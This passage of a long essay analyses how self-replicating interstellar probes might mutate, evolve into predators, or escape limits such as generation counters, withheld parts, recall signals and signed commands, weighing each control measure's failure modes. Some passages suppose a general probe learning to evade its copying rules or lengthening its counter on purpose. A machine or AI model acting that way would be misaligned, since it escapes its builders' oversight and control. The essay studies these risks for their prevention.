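A probe can also pass on a single defect while the rest of it remains sound. Freitas and Merkle quote the nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix, who imagines a robot arm with a construction error that makes the arms it builds likely to have the same error. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, compares this to prions, misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold without any change in DNA. Checking the probe's description would not reveal this kind of defect.

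Ellery replies to Kowald in one sentence, saying that manufacturing integrity "may be maintained through precision measurement and calibration", and cites a popular history of precision engineering. He gives no design, but the principle is sound. Suppose each probe copies a part from its parent's, with a random error of a thousandth of a millimetre. After 10,000 generations, the typical error has grown to a tenth of a millimetre, or to a centimetre if all the errors are in the same direction. If each probe instead makes the part to a length in its stored description, and measures that length against a wavelength of light, the error stays at about a thousandth of a millimetre in every generation, because wavelengths don't wear out and every probe can use the original standard.

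Measurement can also break the inheritance that Phoenix and Yudkowsky describe, because a defective arm fails inspection whatever its parent was like. But this protects only the properties that the designers chose to measure. The measuring instruments are also checkers that the probe has to build with its own tools, so the earlier calculations about broken checkers apply to them.

### Could an altered copy evolve?

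If an alteration does get through, the most likely result is a probe that doesn't work. An alteration alone is not enough for evolution. Freitas and Merkle give three conditions: the replicators multiply, offspring resemble their parents, and the resemblance is sometimes inexact. Some of the differences must also affect how well the replicators survive or how fast they copy themselves. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), random damage only degrades a machine that cannot reproduce, but a self-reproducing machine may turn some of the damage into useful mutations.

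A replicator is evolvable if it can produce altered copies that still work and that selection can favour. LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, tested whether replicators are automatically evolvable. They used Avida, a simulated world in which short computer programs compete for memory and processing time. Each program is a string of instructions drawn from a set of 26. To reproduce, it must reserve memory, copy itself there and split off the copy.

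Most Avida experiments begin with a program that a human wrote, so its ability to evolve might be a product of its design. LaBar and colleagues therefore generated a billion random programs at each of three lengths and looked for any that could replicate. They counted a program only if its offspring could replicate too. They found 170:

| Length in instructions | Random programs | Replicators found |
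|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 billion | 6 |
| 15 | 1 billion | 58 |
| 30 | 1 billion | 106 |

When the experimenters switched off all mutation, only the six shortest replicators could copy themselves exactly. The others still altered their offspring because of how their own instructions worked.

In the first test of evolvability, programs could gain an advantage only by copying themselves faster. LaBar and colleagues evolved ten populations of 3,600 programs from each replicator for 1,000 generations, with about one instruction altered every ten divisions. Most of the replicators more than doubled their fitness. The researchers classed the roughly 3 per cent that did not as evolutionarily sterile, though some of these may have improved a little.

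The second test rewarded programs for evolving up to nine logical operations. Each of the 58 replicators of length 15 was run ten times, with a population of 10,000 over 10,000 generations. All 58 evolved at least one operation in at least one run. The human-written program, also 15 instructions long, did worst. It evolved none of the operations in nine of its ten runs and two in the other.

The first result is a warning to probe designers that a working replicator will usually be able to evolve if its copies vary. The hand-written program's poor performance is more encouraging, but it is a single example, and even that program evolved. Evolution is also easy in Avida, because any string of its instructions is a legal program and the experimenters supply the mutations. The study measured what happens to replicators when copying errors occur, but it didn't estimate how often a well-protected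 probe would make those errors.

In *Self-Replicating Strands that Self-Assemble into User-Specified Meshes*, Ewaschuk and Turney (2005) tried to build a replicator that would not mutate. In their simulation, JohnnyVon 2.0, four types of small machine drift in a virtual liquid. A strand of linked machines attracts loose ones of matching types, which link into a second strand alongside it, and the two strands then separate. When loose machines become scarce, the strands fold into shapes such as triangles or hexagons and join into a mesh.

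An earlier version, JohnnyVon 1.0, deliberately allowed mutation and showed limited evolution. Its machines attracted one another through fields of varying size, which sometimes caused accidental bonds that changed the strand's sequence. Ewaschuk and Turney gave the new machines fields of constant size that switch off when not in use. They also blocked new bonds while a machine's existing bonds were at the wrong angle. If a strand loses a bond unexpectedly, a signal spreads along it and the strand shatters into loose machines, which other strands can use.

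Shattering was relatively rare in Ewaschuk and Turney's simulations, and the largest mesh they show contains 234 triangles. But they acknowledge that copying errors can still occur, because it is very difficult to eliminate every source of them among parts that move in continuous space. They don't report an error rate. Their design is still a useful model for a probe because it physically destroys faulty machines as well as checking a code. A real probe would have the same difficulty with continuous motion, and it would have far more parts.

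### Auditing a design against evolution

Freitas and Merkle recommend that designers make replicators unable to evolve even when errors occur. They quote Yudkowsky, who asks whether anyone has audited the design to make sure no probable small mutation leads to another working design. Living things would fail such an audit, because they are the result of many small changes that worked. Yudkowsky expects random damage to ruin human designs, which tend to contain precise patterns that break easily. By the same reasoning, engineers should avoid designing a replicator with evolutionary software, which reaches its results through small workable changes.

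Ellery and Eiben similarly suggest that engineers might design a replicator in which every mutation is fatal to reproduction. But a replicator's description may contain parts that have no effect on copying, such as the part specifying the added device D in von Neumann's scheme. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026), certain simulated replicators use an instruction that copies all 32 bytes of their program, including bytes that play no part in replication. Offspring inherit changes to those bytes and can still replicate. A probe's instructions for choosing an asteroid or avoiding inhabited worlds might also have no effect on copying, in which case damage to them would not stop the probe from reproducing.

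Freitas and Merkle also say that replicators are less likely to evolve if they cannot exchange parts of their descriptions, if the description has a fixed length, and if each part has only one job. They warn against redundancy because robots with larger genotypes have evolved higher fitness in experiments. A probe can still use duplicate copies for error correction if it constantly compares them and restores any that differ. Without this comparison, a duplicate could change while the original kept working.

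An audit would also be a very large task. LaBar and colleagues found that one generally has to run an Avida program to learn whether it will replicate. A description of 10¹² bits has 10¹² possible single-bit changes and about 5 × 10²³ pairs of changes. A million computers that each simulated one altered probe per second, which is optimistic, would finish the single changes in 12 days but would need about 16 billion years for the pairs. Auditors could examine the likeliest faults and the most dangerous parts of the design, but not every combination.

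Ellery and Eiben conclude that error-correcting codes slow evolution but do not stop it, and that a growing population will eventually diverge. Very few altered descriptions would pass a 256-bit check, so the time this takes would depend mainly on the checkers and the measuring instruments. An altered line's later behavior would depend on whether it could spread faster than the original.

### What narrowness contributes to fidelity

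A narrow probe's description is unchanged if every bit is the same as at launch, and a checker can test this without interpreting the description. A probe that learns is supposed to change, so comparing its description with the original would reject useful knowledge along with dangerous errors. To separate the two, the checker would have to evaluate what the probe has learned. Freitas and Merkle consider replicators less safe the more information they can gather from their surroundings and the more of it they can pass on.

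A generally intelligent probe can be copied as accurately as a narrow one. Its stored mind is also a string of bits, and a 256-bit check works as well on it as on a list of instructions. The builders could require every general probe to give its offspring the original mind and nothing it had learned from its own experience. The inherited description would then be as stable as a narrow probe's. However, each probe could still change through learning during its working life, and one that learned to evade the rule could pass on its altered mind.

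Narrow probes may need some freedom to adjust as well. Ellery and Eiben would control their replicators with simple neural networks, trained in advance and then fixed so that the machines cannot learn. But printed circuits vary, so each network needs some fine-tuning to match its hardware. Ellery and Eiben call this a quandary because fine-tuning is the kind of change they want to forbid. A designer could limit the size of the adjustments and exclude them from the description passed to the next probe. The adjustments would still need checking, because two correctly built probes would no longer have identical settings.

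A narrow probe can also test only for the faults on its list. The brilliant probe Wiley envisions might notice an inherited defect in a robot arm that no instrument was designed to measure. Intelligence could therefore improve the inspection for physical defects, even though it makes the probe itself harder to check.

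## If one line of probes did change, would it spread or be stopped?

An altered line can replace the original probes without interfering with them. Suppose a star system contains a thousand originals that copy themselves every five years, and one altered probe that, like its descendants, copies itself every four. After 200 years, the originals have doubled 40 times and the altered line 50 times, so there are about 10¹⁵ of each. An asteroid belt like ours could supply material for only about six more years of copying. The advantage is much smaller between stars. If each flight takes a century, saving one year per copy makes the altered line advance only 1 per cent faster.

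Predation by other probes might also hold an altered line back. In a 2005 review of astrobiology, Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested that probes might evolve to prey on one another, which would limit their numbers and slow their spread through the Galaxy. In an extended version that Wiley describes, a food web forms, and its members stop exploring and chase one another in some corner of the Galaxy. Chyba and Hand did not calculate the size of this effect, and they doubted that anyone could confidently choose the numbers needed to do so.

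### A changed rule about raw material

A predator probe takes other probes apart and builds copies of itself from them. It needs no more intelligence than the probe it descends from. A narrow probe might have a rule to mine any body rich in iron and nickel unless the body carries the fleet's identifying mark. If a heritable change removes that exception, other probes become the best source of material in the system, because their metal is already refined and many of their parts are finished. In *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, Forgan (2019) expects cannibalism to be the most energy-efficient way for a probe to copy itself.

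*Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (Chen, Ni and Ong, 2022) describes the change as a failure to recognize other probes as "self", much as the Nadjs predicted in a 1982 letter. Chen, Ni and Ong expect designers to define "self" broadly enough to include slightly altered copies. A probe would then become a predator only if a change damaged its recognition system.

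### The predator and prey equations

Both studies use the Lotka-Volterra equations, which ecologists use for animals such as foxes and rabbits. Let x be the number of original probes and y the number of predators. Their rates of change are

dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = δxy − γy

The terms have the following meanings:

- αx is the rate at which the originals copy themselves.
- βxy is the rate at which predators destroy originals. It contains both numbers because it depends on how often the two kinds meet.
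- δxy is the rate at which predators build new predators from the originals they destroy.
- γy is the rate at which predators wear out or break down.

In this simple form, the two populations rise and fall in cycles. Predators multiply while originals are plentiful, then run short of prey and die off, and the originals recover. The populations are in balance when x = γ/δ and y = α/β. The number of originals at balance therefore depends only on γ and δ, which describe the predators. If the builders had designed the originals to copy themselves faster, there would be more predators at balance but the same number of originals.

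The equations also allow a population to fall to a small fraction of one individual and then recover. Chen and colleagues point out that a real population that small could die out instead.

### Forgan's network of stars

Forgan applied the equations to 500 simulated stars between about 23,000 and 33,000 light years from the centre of the Galaxy, connected by the shortest set of links that joined them all. Each star had its own populations of originals and predators, which travelled along the links. He gave each star a carrying capacity K, the largest number of originals it could support, by changing the first term to αx(1 − x/K).

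In the standard version, K was 20,000 probes. The simulation began with 1,800 originals and 1,000 predators at a single star. Forgan then varied the growth rate, the carrying capacity and the outflow rate, which sets how readily probes leave for neighbouring stars:

| What Forgan varied | Values | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all stars alike) | Outflow rate 10⁻³ | Cycles of about 9 million years that fade into a steady state |
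| Outflow rate, the same at every star | 10⁻⁹ | 200 to 400 million years of adjustment, then almost the same steady totals |
| Originals' growth rate, from star to star | 0.5 to 2.0 per million years | Lasting cycles, mostly of about 8.8 million years |
| Carrying capacity, from star to star | 5,000 to 30,000 | Smaller fluctuations with no clear period |
| Outflow rate, from star to star | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | The two kinds cycle with different periods at single stars but with the same period overall |

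Both kinds survived in every case. Forgan concluded that predators would leave far too many probes to explain why nobody has seen any.

With Forgan's standard values, the equations balance at 1,000 originals and about 430 predators per star, so the builders still lose 95 per cent of the originals each star could support. The predators die out only if γ/δ is larger than K, meaning that even a full population of originals could not sustain them. For that, they would have to be 20 times worse at living off originals than Forgan assumed. The builders therefore cannot rely on predation to remove a faulty line, whether the faulty probes are the predators or the prey.

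The periods in the table depend on very slow copying. At Forgan's standard growth rate, the originals double every 1.2 million years, whereas Ellery expects a probe to copy itself within a few years. If all the rates within a star system were scaled up to give a five-year doubling time, a nine-million-year cycle would take about 40 years. Travel between stars could not speed up by the same factor.

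Forgan also assumed that raw material never runs out and that predators do not eat each other, but he thought relaxing these assumptions would not change his conclusion. A more important assumption is that predators can live only on other probes.

### Predators that can also mine

A fox starves without rabbits, but a probe that has started to dismantle other probes probably still has its excavators and furnaces. Chen and colleagues consider it unlikely that a mutation would make a probe feed on other probes and also stop it from mining. They therefore add two terms to the equations:

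dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx

Predators copy themselves from ordinary raw material at rate Ay, and originals mutate into predators at rate Bx. The main example starts with 300 probes of each kind and uses α = 1, β = 0.5, γ = 0.2, δ = 0.1, A = 0.95 and B = 0.01, in arbitrary units. The originals soon die out, and the predators keep multiplying exponentially.

In the equations, the originals decline whenever there are more than (α − B)/β predators, which is about two in this example. Predators that can mine grow at a rate of at least A − γ = 0.75 even if they never find an original, so their number eventually exceeds two and never falls back. The result is the same if B is zero, so a single mutation is enough.

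These predators win even though they multiply at a rate of only 0.75, compared with 1 for the originals if left alone. An altered line can therefore win without copying itself faster than the others if it also destroys them.

The outcome is very different if predators cannot mine (A = 0):

| Predators | Originals | Predators' own numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Can mine, and break down slowly (γ = 0.2) | Die out | Grow exponentially |
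| Cannot mine, and break down slowly (γ = 0.2) | Cycle around 2 | Cycle around 2 |
| Cannot mine, and break down very quickly (γ = 5,000) | Settle at about 47,600 | Settle at about 2 |

Even in the last case, some predators remain, because mutation and the huge supply of prey keep replacing the ones that break down.

Chen and colleagues advise against programming a probe to stop foraging once it can no longer recognize its own kind. They argue that linking the two systems makes it more likely that one mutation affects both, and that it might produce predators that eat only original probes. The total number of probes would then stop growing exponentially. They would rather have predators that can mine, because the builders wanted exponential growth.

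That advice makes sense for maximising the number of probes but not for controlling them, because the probes that fill the Galaxy would be altered ones. Chen and colleagues also expect new predators to arise and replace the old ones repeatedly, so the probes could become less and less like the ones the builders launched. Their warning about linked systems is still useful, since a safeguard may fail together with the behaviour it is supposed to stop.

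### Can predators catch the front?

Chen and colleagues' equations don't include distance, so they describe a single star system better than a galaxy. Wiley's objection to Chyba and Hand is based on distance. Predators on Earth can limit their prey because they can catch it. A predatory probe can hardly catch an original probe travelling between stars at a tenth of the speed of light, so it must find its prey at a star. The originals do stop at stars to copy themselves, but predators have to stop for the same reason, so the originals keep their lead if they always send their copies outward at full speed.

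Wiley compares the original probes to bacteria spreading across a petri dish, forming a growing disk centred on their home star. The predators form a later disk, centred on the star where the first of them arose. Because the predators' disk grows no faster than the originals' disk, it never covers it. Predators that copied themselves less often could save time, but Wiley thinks they could then overtake the originals in only one direction.

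This argument assumes that both kinds need equally long stops, but predators that use ready-made parts might need less time. Suppose that flights of ten light years take 100 years, that an original needs five years to copy itself, and that a predator needs no time at all. The predators gain five years with every hop. If they arose at a star 1,000 years after the front passed, they would catch the front on their side of the disk after 200 hops, or 2,000 light years. Real predators would gain less per hop, but the Galaxy is wide enough for many hops.

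Wiley's argument also fails once the front reaches the edge of the Galaxy, because the originals have nowhere left to go. He concedes that perfectly lethal predators would then eventually wipe out defenceless originals. Probes that stay behind at explored stars are in danger much earlier, as Nicholson and Forgan note when summarising his argument in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013).

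Predators may also stop the originals from reaching some stars. If predators arise at the eastern edge of the disk, the originals still reach the western end of the Galaxy, but the region beyond the predators, which Wiley calls a predator shadow, stays unexplored. If predators arise at enough places around the home star, they can enclose the originals completely.

Wiley argues that this would not hide extraterrestrial probes from us, because the regions explored by different civilizations would overlap and fill the gaps, and because the necessary mutations should be very rare. He estimates their rarity by comparing probes that copy themselves to dividing cells. Nicholson and Forgan reject the comparison because each probe probably has many parts that correspond to cells, as well as complex software. The overlap between civilizations' regions would not help builders who have lost control of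 their own fleet.

### Could a second fleet hunt the first?

Builders who learned of a faulty line might send other probes to destroy it. The same equations apply, with the faulty probes as prey and the hunters as predators.

Hunters that can copy themselves only from faulty probes seem safe because they should disappear once those probes are gone, but they run short of faulty probes before destroying them all. With Forgan's standard values, they would reduce the faulty line from 20,000 probes per star to 1,000 and no further. If the hunters later broke down, the remaining faulty probes could multiply again.

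Hunters that can also mine would do better and, according to Chen and colleagues' equations, would exterminate the faulty line. But the builders would have released a fleet that multiplies exponentially, doesn't need prey and uses other probes as raw material. The builders would need a reliable way to stop this new fleet, and if they had one, they could have built it into the first fleet.

The builders could avoid this risk with hunters that do not copy themselves, but they would have to build every one. That might be possible at first, since only about 130 stars lie within 20 light years of home, but roughly ten million lie within 1,000 light years.

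Any fleet launched from home would also arrive late. If a faulty line arose 1,000 light years away, it could spread about another 1,000 light years in every direction before hunters travelling at a tenth of the speed of light reached the place where it began. The faulty probes have the advantage under Wiley's argument about the front, because the hunters start far behind and also have to stop to copy themselves.

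The hunters also have to recognize their targets. A probe whose copying limit has failed may look exactly like a sound one until it exceeds the limit. A strict test would destroy sound probes that differ only in how their circuits are fine-tuned, while a loose test would miss some faulty ones.

A more promising plan is to make every probe able to dismantle any altered copies it meets. The probes policing a newly altered line would then already be nearby, and they would greatly outnumber it. Chen and colleagues define the predator as whichever kind of probe gains from the encounters. If the originals usually won, they would be the predators. Because they can also mine, they would reduce the altered line to the few probes that new mutations kept producing.

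Under this plan, every probe would carry the tools and instructions for taking other probes apart, so a fault in one probe's recognition system could turn it into a predator. If the fault were in the original design, the whole fleet could begin to destroy itself without any mutation.

### Probes built to destroy

Some builders might want their probes to do harm. The astronomer and science fiction writer David Brin called this possibility "deadly probes" in *The 'Great Silence'*, his 1983 review of explanations for the apparent absence of extraterrestrials. According to one summary of the review, perhaps one civilization in 10,000 is paranoid or xenophobic and sends out self-replicating probes that destroy other civilizations soon after they discover radio. Brin considered this consistent with all the known facts. Others call it the berserker hypothesis, after the killing machines in Fred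 Saberhagen's novels. Brin also mentions in *Xenology* that a civilization could release such machines by accident.

A deadly probe could be narrow, since it only has to detect radio signals, travel to their source and attack. Such probes would be doing what their builders intended, so accurate copying would preserve the danger. A fleet of hunters would have most of the same abilities but a different description of the target. A mistake in that description, or an outsider who rewrote it, might turn the hunters into deadly probes.

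Humanity's survival is some evidence that no such probes are nearby. In *Hunters in the dark*, Sandberg and Armstrong (2013) used game theory to predict that even slowly replicating deadly probes would very likely have found and destroyed humanity by now. The evidence is weaker if the probes wait at distant stars until they detect a signal. Humans have used radio for little more than a century, so a probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could have detected us and arrived by now only if it started within about ten light years. But if probes had copied themselves to every star, there would be one in the Solar System, which would have had ample time to respond.

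## Would a limit on copying or an off switch hold between the stars?

If a faulty line of probes stopped copying by itself or on command, its builders would not need to hunt it down. Engineers have suggested four ways to stop copying: a counter that runs out, a dependence on supplies from home, instructions sent from a central transmitter, and a recall signal. Most of these ideas come from plans for lunar factories or microscopic machines, whose builders would never be far away.

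### A counter that runs out

In his 2022 paper on curbing replication, Ellery proposed a generation counter that works similarly to the Hayflick limit, which is about 50 divisions in ordinary human cells. This limit depends on telomeres, stretches of repetitive DNA that cap the chromosomes. A cell cannot copy the very end of a chromosome, so it loses 50 to 200 letters of telomere at every division. When the telomeres become too short, the cell stops dividing or dies.

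His machine stores its description in magnetic core memory, an old technology in which each bit is the direction of magnetization of a small ring. Core memory tolerates radiation well, and the computers of the Apollo spacecraft and the Space Shuttle used it. A row of blank cells, the tail, leads into the cells that hold the description. Its length is the number of generations the builders allow. Each round of copying has four steps:

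1. The parent removes one cell from its own tail.
2. A second counter sets how many copies the parent makes in this round, normally two.
3. The parent assembles a blank memory for each copy, with a tail as short as its own has become.
4. The parent copies the description into the blank memory.

A probe with no tail left cannot start copying itself. Ellery wants the parent to remove a physical cell because that is more robust than changing a number in software. The parent's own tail must shrink too because, unlike a dividing biological cell, a probe still exists after it builds a copy, and with a full-length tail it could keep founding new lines.

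A counter limits the number of generations, but its effect on the number of probes depends on how they travel. With two copies per round, a counter of 24 cells allows at most 282 billion probes. If all of them stayed in one star system and each weighed as much as Tipler's 1,000-ton payload, they would use about 0.01 per cent of an asteroid belt like ours. But probes that cross the Galaxy in hops of ten light years need a counter of 10,000 cells, and fewer than 35 rounds in one system would exhaust the belt. A counter long enough for that journey would therefore not protect the systems along the way.

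The builders could add a local counter that resets at each new star. However, any mechanism that resets a counter may also reset it at the wrong time. In living cells, the enzyme telomerase does the resetting by rebuilding telomeres. The cells that produce eggs and sperm need it, while most others keep it switched off. According to Ellery, 85 to 90 per cent of human tumours have switched it on again. Most other tumours lengthen their telomeres by copying the sequence from one chromosome to another, and a tumour under treatment can switch from telomerase to this method.

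Ellery found a similar weakness in his own design. The tail is reliable if each parent makes one copy per generation. Making two copies requires the second counter, and if that malfunctions, the parent may never stop copying itself, which he calls exactly analogous to cancer.

One can calculate how much protection the tail would still give. Suppose that the second counter sticks, that all descendants inherit the fault, and that every probe with any tail left builds one copy per period. No line can be longer than 24 generations, but each parent can have any number of offspring. After n periods the population is

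N(n) = C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,24)

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k periods out of n, and counts the probes that are k generations from the founder. Without a tail, the population would be 2ⁿ and would exhaust the belt after little more than 50 periods. A perfectly working tail of 24 cells would delay this by only one or two periods.

They could avoid the second counter by allowing one copy per round, so that every copy uses up one of the parent's cells. The fleet would then need 38 rounds instead of 24 to reach its full size, which is a small delay when flights take up most of the time.

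The tail is difficult to check because it is supposed to change from copy to copy, so a code that compares the probe with the original design cannot cover it. Ellery and Eiben mention a Hayflick limit as a function worth protecting with several duplicates and a majority vote. A stricter rule could be modeled on cells, which respond to their shortest telomeres rather than the average. If a probe had five tails and stopped when the shortest ran out, it would exceed its limit only if faults lengthened all five or the part that reads them failed.

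Ellery adds a stored computer virus as a final safeguard. If a probe begins a third copy in one round, the virus disables the probe's controlling neural networks, resetting each one to output only its own settings. He considered setting all the networks' connections to zero, but metal whiskers might grow across the gaps and restore some of them. The virus works only if something other than the stuck counter detects the third copy.

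Ellery is not convinced that runaway copying is realistic. In Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*, he points out that machines can spread only as far as their resources allow. But this limit is not very reassuring, because an asteroid belt could supply enough material for more than two million billion probes.

Either kind of probe could carry a counter, but it is safer in a narrow one. A general probe might lengthen its tail on purpose, while a narrow probe would do so only through a fault or a design mistake, such as a repair routine that treats a short tail as damage.

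### Parts that only home can supply

Freitas and Merkle use the word "vitamin" for a part that a replicator needs but cannot make. A probe that needs vitamins has incomplete closure, and its builders can limit its copying by limiting the supply. If closure is measured by mass, the 90 to 96 per cent closure in the 1980 NASA study would mean that each copy of Freitas's 450-tonne factory needs 18 to 45 tonnes of vitamins.

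A cautious builder could deliberately leave probes unable to make the parts Marinko lists as hardest (semiconductors, precision bearings, sensors and insulation). Marinko presents these parts as reasons why self-replicating probes may never work. He notes that a modern chip factory draws on tens of thousands of specialized inputs, so a copying error is extremely unlikely to give a probe the ability to make chips, even though it might break a counter that limits copying.

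The builders could not sensibly deliver the parts from home. Even at 18 tonnes per copy, 282 billion probes would need about 5 trillion tonnes, and the builders would lose most of the savings that make self-replication attractive. They could instead choose one very light part and send a stock of it with the first probe. If each copy needed a one-gram chip, 1,000 tonnes of chips would be enough for a billion copies. Each probe would pass part of its stock to the copies it made.

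Such a stock of chips limits the total number of probes directly, whatever happens to their counters. A line of probes that dismantled others for their chips could outgrow its rivals, but it could not increase the total number of chips. The limit fails if a probe finds a substitute for the chip or receives instructions for making one. A probe with a universal constructor would need only the instructions to make more chips.

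This limit shortens the probe's working life. Marinko points out that radiation damages materials, that joints and thin films slowly change even in storage, and that engineers have almost no experience of machines older than 50 years. A probe that cannot make chips can replace worn-out ones only from its stock, and those spares age too. The builders would have to find a part that lasts for thousands of years and that the probe cannot make.

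This limit depends more on the probe being narrow than a counter does. A general probe that understood what the chip did might invent another way to do it, even without any relevant instructions from its builders.

### Ellery and Eiben's six measures

Builders can also withhold a raw material instead of a finished part. Ellery and Eiben included two such switches in their 2019 plan for self-replicating machines on the Moon. They modelled the plan on the Royal Navy's layered air defence, in which an attacker who gets past one system meets the next. It has six layers:

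| Measure | How it works on the Moon | Would it work at another star? |
|---|---|---|
| Central manufacture | One production centre builds all the machines | No, unless home supplied every probe |
| Salt switch | Earth controls the supply of sodium and chlorine | Only where both elements are scarce |
| Metal switch | A depot at the lunar south pole controls tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium from asteroids | No, because the probes mine asteroids themselves |
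| Fixed neural networks | The machines cannot learn | Yes, but they would explore less well |
| Receive-only radio | The machines cannot pool their computing power | Partly, because explorers must report home |
| Error-detecting codes | Copies keep to the original design | Yes |

On the Moon, the two switches would be powerful. Without salt, the machines could not make clear glass, silicone plastics, some sensors or certain magnets for their motors, and they would lose a process for extracting metal from lunar rock. Without the asteroid metals, they would have no tool steel, ferrite magnets or cathodes for the vacuum tubes in their computers.

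Ellery and Eiben call the two switches and the codes the backbone of the plan. They reject central manufacture as impractical because it would remove much of the benefit of self-replication. They also warn that supply depots become bottlenecks as the machines multiply, and that the salt switch would not work even on Mars.

In 2022, Ellery reviewed the kill switches and the error-detecting codes and wrote that only the codes would apply to an interstellar probe. He did not mention the fixed networks or the receive-only radio there, but neither depends on supplies, so they could still work too. All these remaining measures only keep a probe as its builders designed it. None stops a healthy probe from copying itself too often, which explains why he turned to counters.

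Ellery and Eiben also considered letting their machines learn or evolve within limits, but they were sceptical. They argued that partial control is more dangerous than none because it gives an illusion of control. This would be too strong as a general rule, since every layer of their own plan is partial, but it is a fair warning against trusting any one layer, especially on a mission where most of the others no longer work.

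### Instructions from a centre

Ralph Merkle, Freitas's co-author, proposed removing the stored description from the replicator. In this broadcast architecture, a central computer holds the plans and sends instructions to many simple constructors. By 1992 he had reduced the constructors to what he called "gutless wonders" (quoted in Freitas and Merkle), which can barely interpret an order to move an arm one nanometre to the left.

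Freitas and Merkle list three advantages: the replicating part becomes smaller and simpler, it can quickly switch to building something else, and it cannot function without the centre. They compare the constructors to ribosomes, which follow messages from the cell's nucleus. In one experiment they cite, molecules that blocked a particular message cut production of the protein it encoded by 98 per cent.

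They call a replicator inherently safe if its design prevents it from surviving mutation or evolving, and if it doesn't compete with living things for resources. The broadcast architecture is one of their main ways of achieving this. Foresight Institute's *Feynman's path to nanotech part 3* proposes using it throughout the Solar System, with scientists on Earth keeping the plans for every self-replicating machine in space. Radio signals cross the planetary part of the Solar System within hours, so the scientists could still respond to what the machines are doing.

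A probe ten light years away would wait 20 years for a reply, so its builders could not guide a robot arm from home. The probe has to carry most of its skills on board. The builders could still withhold the description of one essential component. A probe would report its arrival, wait for the missing description, build one copy and then erase the description.

Under this scheme, a probe D light years from home waits 2D years for permission. If each hop is ten light years, the total wait over n hops is

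20 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 10n(n + 1) years

Getting 1,000 light years from home takes 10,000 years of flight and 101,000 years of waiting. Getting 50,000 light years away takes 250 million years, close to the 300 million that Tipler allowed for the whole Galaxy. The scheme is slow but not absurd, provided that someone at home is still answering. It fails if a probe keeps the description and passes it on, because its descendants no longer have to ask for it.

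Builders could avoid the wait by putting a transmitter with full plans at every star. The constructors there would be harmless without a transmitter, but somebody would have to build the transmitters, and a fleet that copies its own transmitters is self-replicating in the ordinary sense.

Freitas and Merkle helped draft safety guidelines for nanotechnology that the Foresight Institute developed in 1999 and 2000. The first development principle in the guidelines is that artificial replicators must not be capable of replicating in a natural, uncontrolled environment. A self-replicating probe has to do that at every star it visits. Freitas and Merkle also want the law to prohibit replicators that are not inherently safe. By that standard, an ordinary self-replicating probe would be illegal however narrow its intelligence.

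### Calling the probes back

A recall signal allows the probes to work independently until something goes wrong. Suppose that a fault arises 1,000 light years from home and that another probe reports it at once. Home learns of it after 1,000 years and replies immediately. Meanwhile, the faulty line has been spreading outward at a tenth of the speed of light. If t is the time in years since the fault arose, the reply overtakes the outermost probes when

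t − 1,000 = 1,000 + 0.1t

which gives t ≈ 2,220 years. The number of copies made by then depends on the replication time. The table gives the number of doublings if nothing else slows the line:

| Distance of the fault from home (light years) | Years until the reply overtakes the line | Doublings at 500 years per copy | Doublings at 1 year per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| 100 | 222 | 0 | 222 |
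| 1,000 | 2,222 | 4 | 2,222 |
| 10,000 | 22,222 | 44 | 22,222 |

If each copy takes 500 years, the fault 1,000 light years away has produced only about 16 probes. Probes that stopped that long at each star would also spread at less than a tenth of the speed of light, so the reply would catch them somewhat earlier.

At one year per copy, recall would come too late unless the fault arose within about 26 light years of home. At any greater distance, the line would exhaust its first asteroid belt, in little more than 50 years, before the reply arrived. The travel limit, which Freitas and Merkle also describe, would keep the line from doubling 2,222 times, but in 2,220 years it could still spread 222 light years from its origin, to about 180,000 stars.

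Slow copying is therefore a safeguard for both narrow and general probes. To make a recall signal usable, builders would have to make a probe wait much longer between copies than the few years Ellery expects, and the mechanism that enforced the wait could fail like any other counter.

The harder problem is that a faulty probe's receiver may also have failed. Suppose that receivers fail independently of the copying fault, in one probe out of a million. Among 16 faulty probes, the chance that any has a failed receiver is about one in 60,000. Among all the probes that could be built from a whole asteroid belt, more than two billion would have failed receivers, and these would survive the recall and keep copying themselves. Receiver failure is even more likely among runaway probes if one fault, such as a damaged computer, both starts the runaway and blocks the signal.

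A better arrangement would stop the probes when a signal ends. Freitas and Merkle cite the rules of *BattleBots*, a televised contest between fighting robots, which require a machine to shut off its motors and weapons within one second of losing its control signal. Operators at home could broadcast a permission to copy and stop broadcasting it if something went wrong. The loss of signal would reach the probes no sooner than a recall order, but a probe with a broken receiver would stop at once. This limit would fail only if a fault let a probe keep running without the signal.

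Builders can make such a fault less likely to produce a working probe. The Foresight guidelines recommend routing control signals throughout a machine so that no part functions independently. Freitas and Merkle advise distributing controls among many sites, so that a copy built without them does not work.

The disadvantage is that the fleet stops if home stops broadcasting for any reason. This suits a builder who mainly fears runaway copying, but not a civilization that sent the probes to help it survive a disaster at home, because the disaster may also stop the broadcasts.

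The guidelines also suggest giving each machine a termination date, which requires no signal. If every copy inherits the same date, it also limits how far the fleet can spread. A fleet that stops after 10,000 years and travels at a tenth of the speed of light can reach no farther than 1,000 light years from home. This would enforce the boundary that Benford proposed in 1982, as long as the clocks kept working and each probe passed on the correct date.

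### Who else could give the orders?

An outsider could take over the channel that builders use to command their probes. If the probes accept only an order to stop, the outsider can end the mission. If they accept new designs, as Ellery wants, the outsider can turn every factory to a different purpose. But builders who close the channel to new designs cannot correct mistakes in the probes' original instructions.

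The usual protection is to encrypt replicators' instructions, as the Foresight guidelines recommend. The physicist Freeman Dyson, quoted by Freitas and Merkle, considered this the most interesting idea in the guidelines. He compared hijacked machines to cells infected by viruses and wondered whether cells had evolved their own encryption.

The builders could digitally sign each command with a secret key kept at home. The probes would carry only the information needed to check the signature, so capturing one would not reveal the key. But the signature method would have to withstand attack for thousands of years, and if it were broken, a replacement would take as long to reach the probes as any other message. An outsider who captured a probe could also rebuild its receiver to accept a different key and then let the probe copy itself. A rival faction at home might also take over the transmitter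 and the genuine key.

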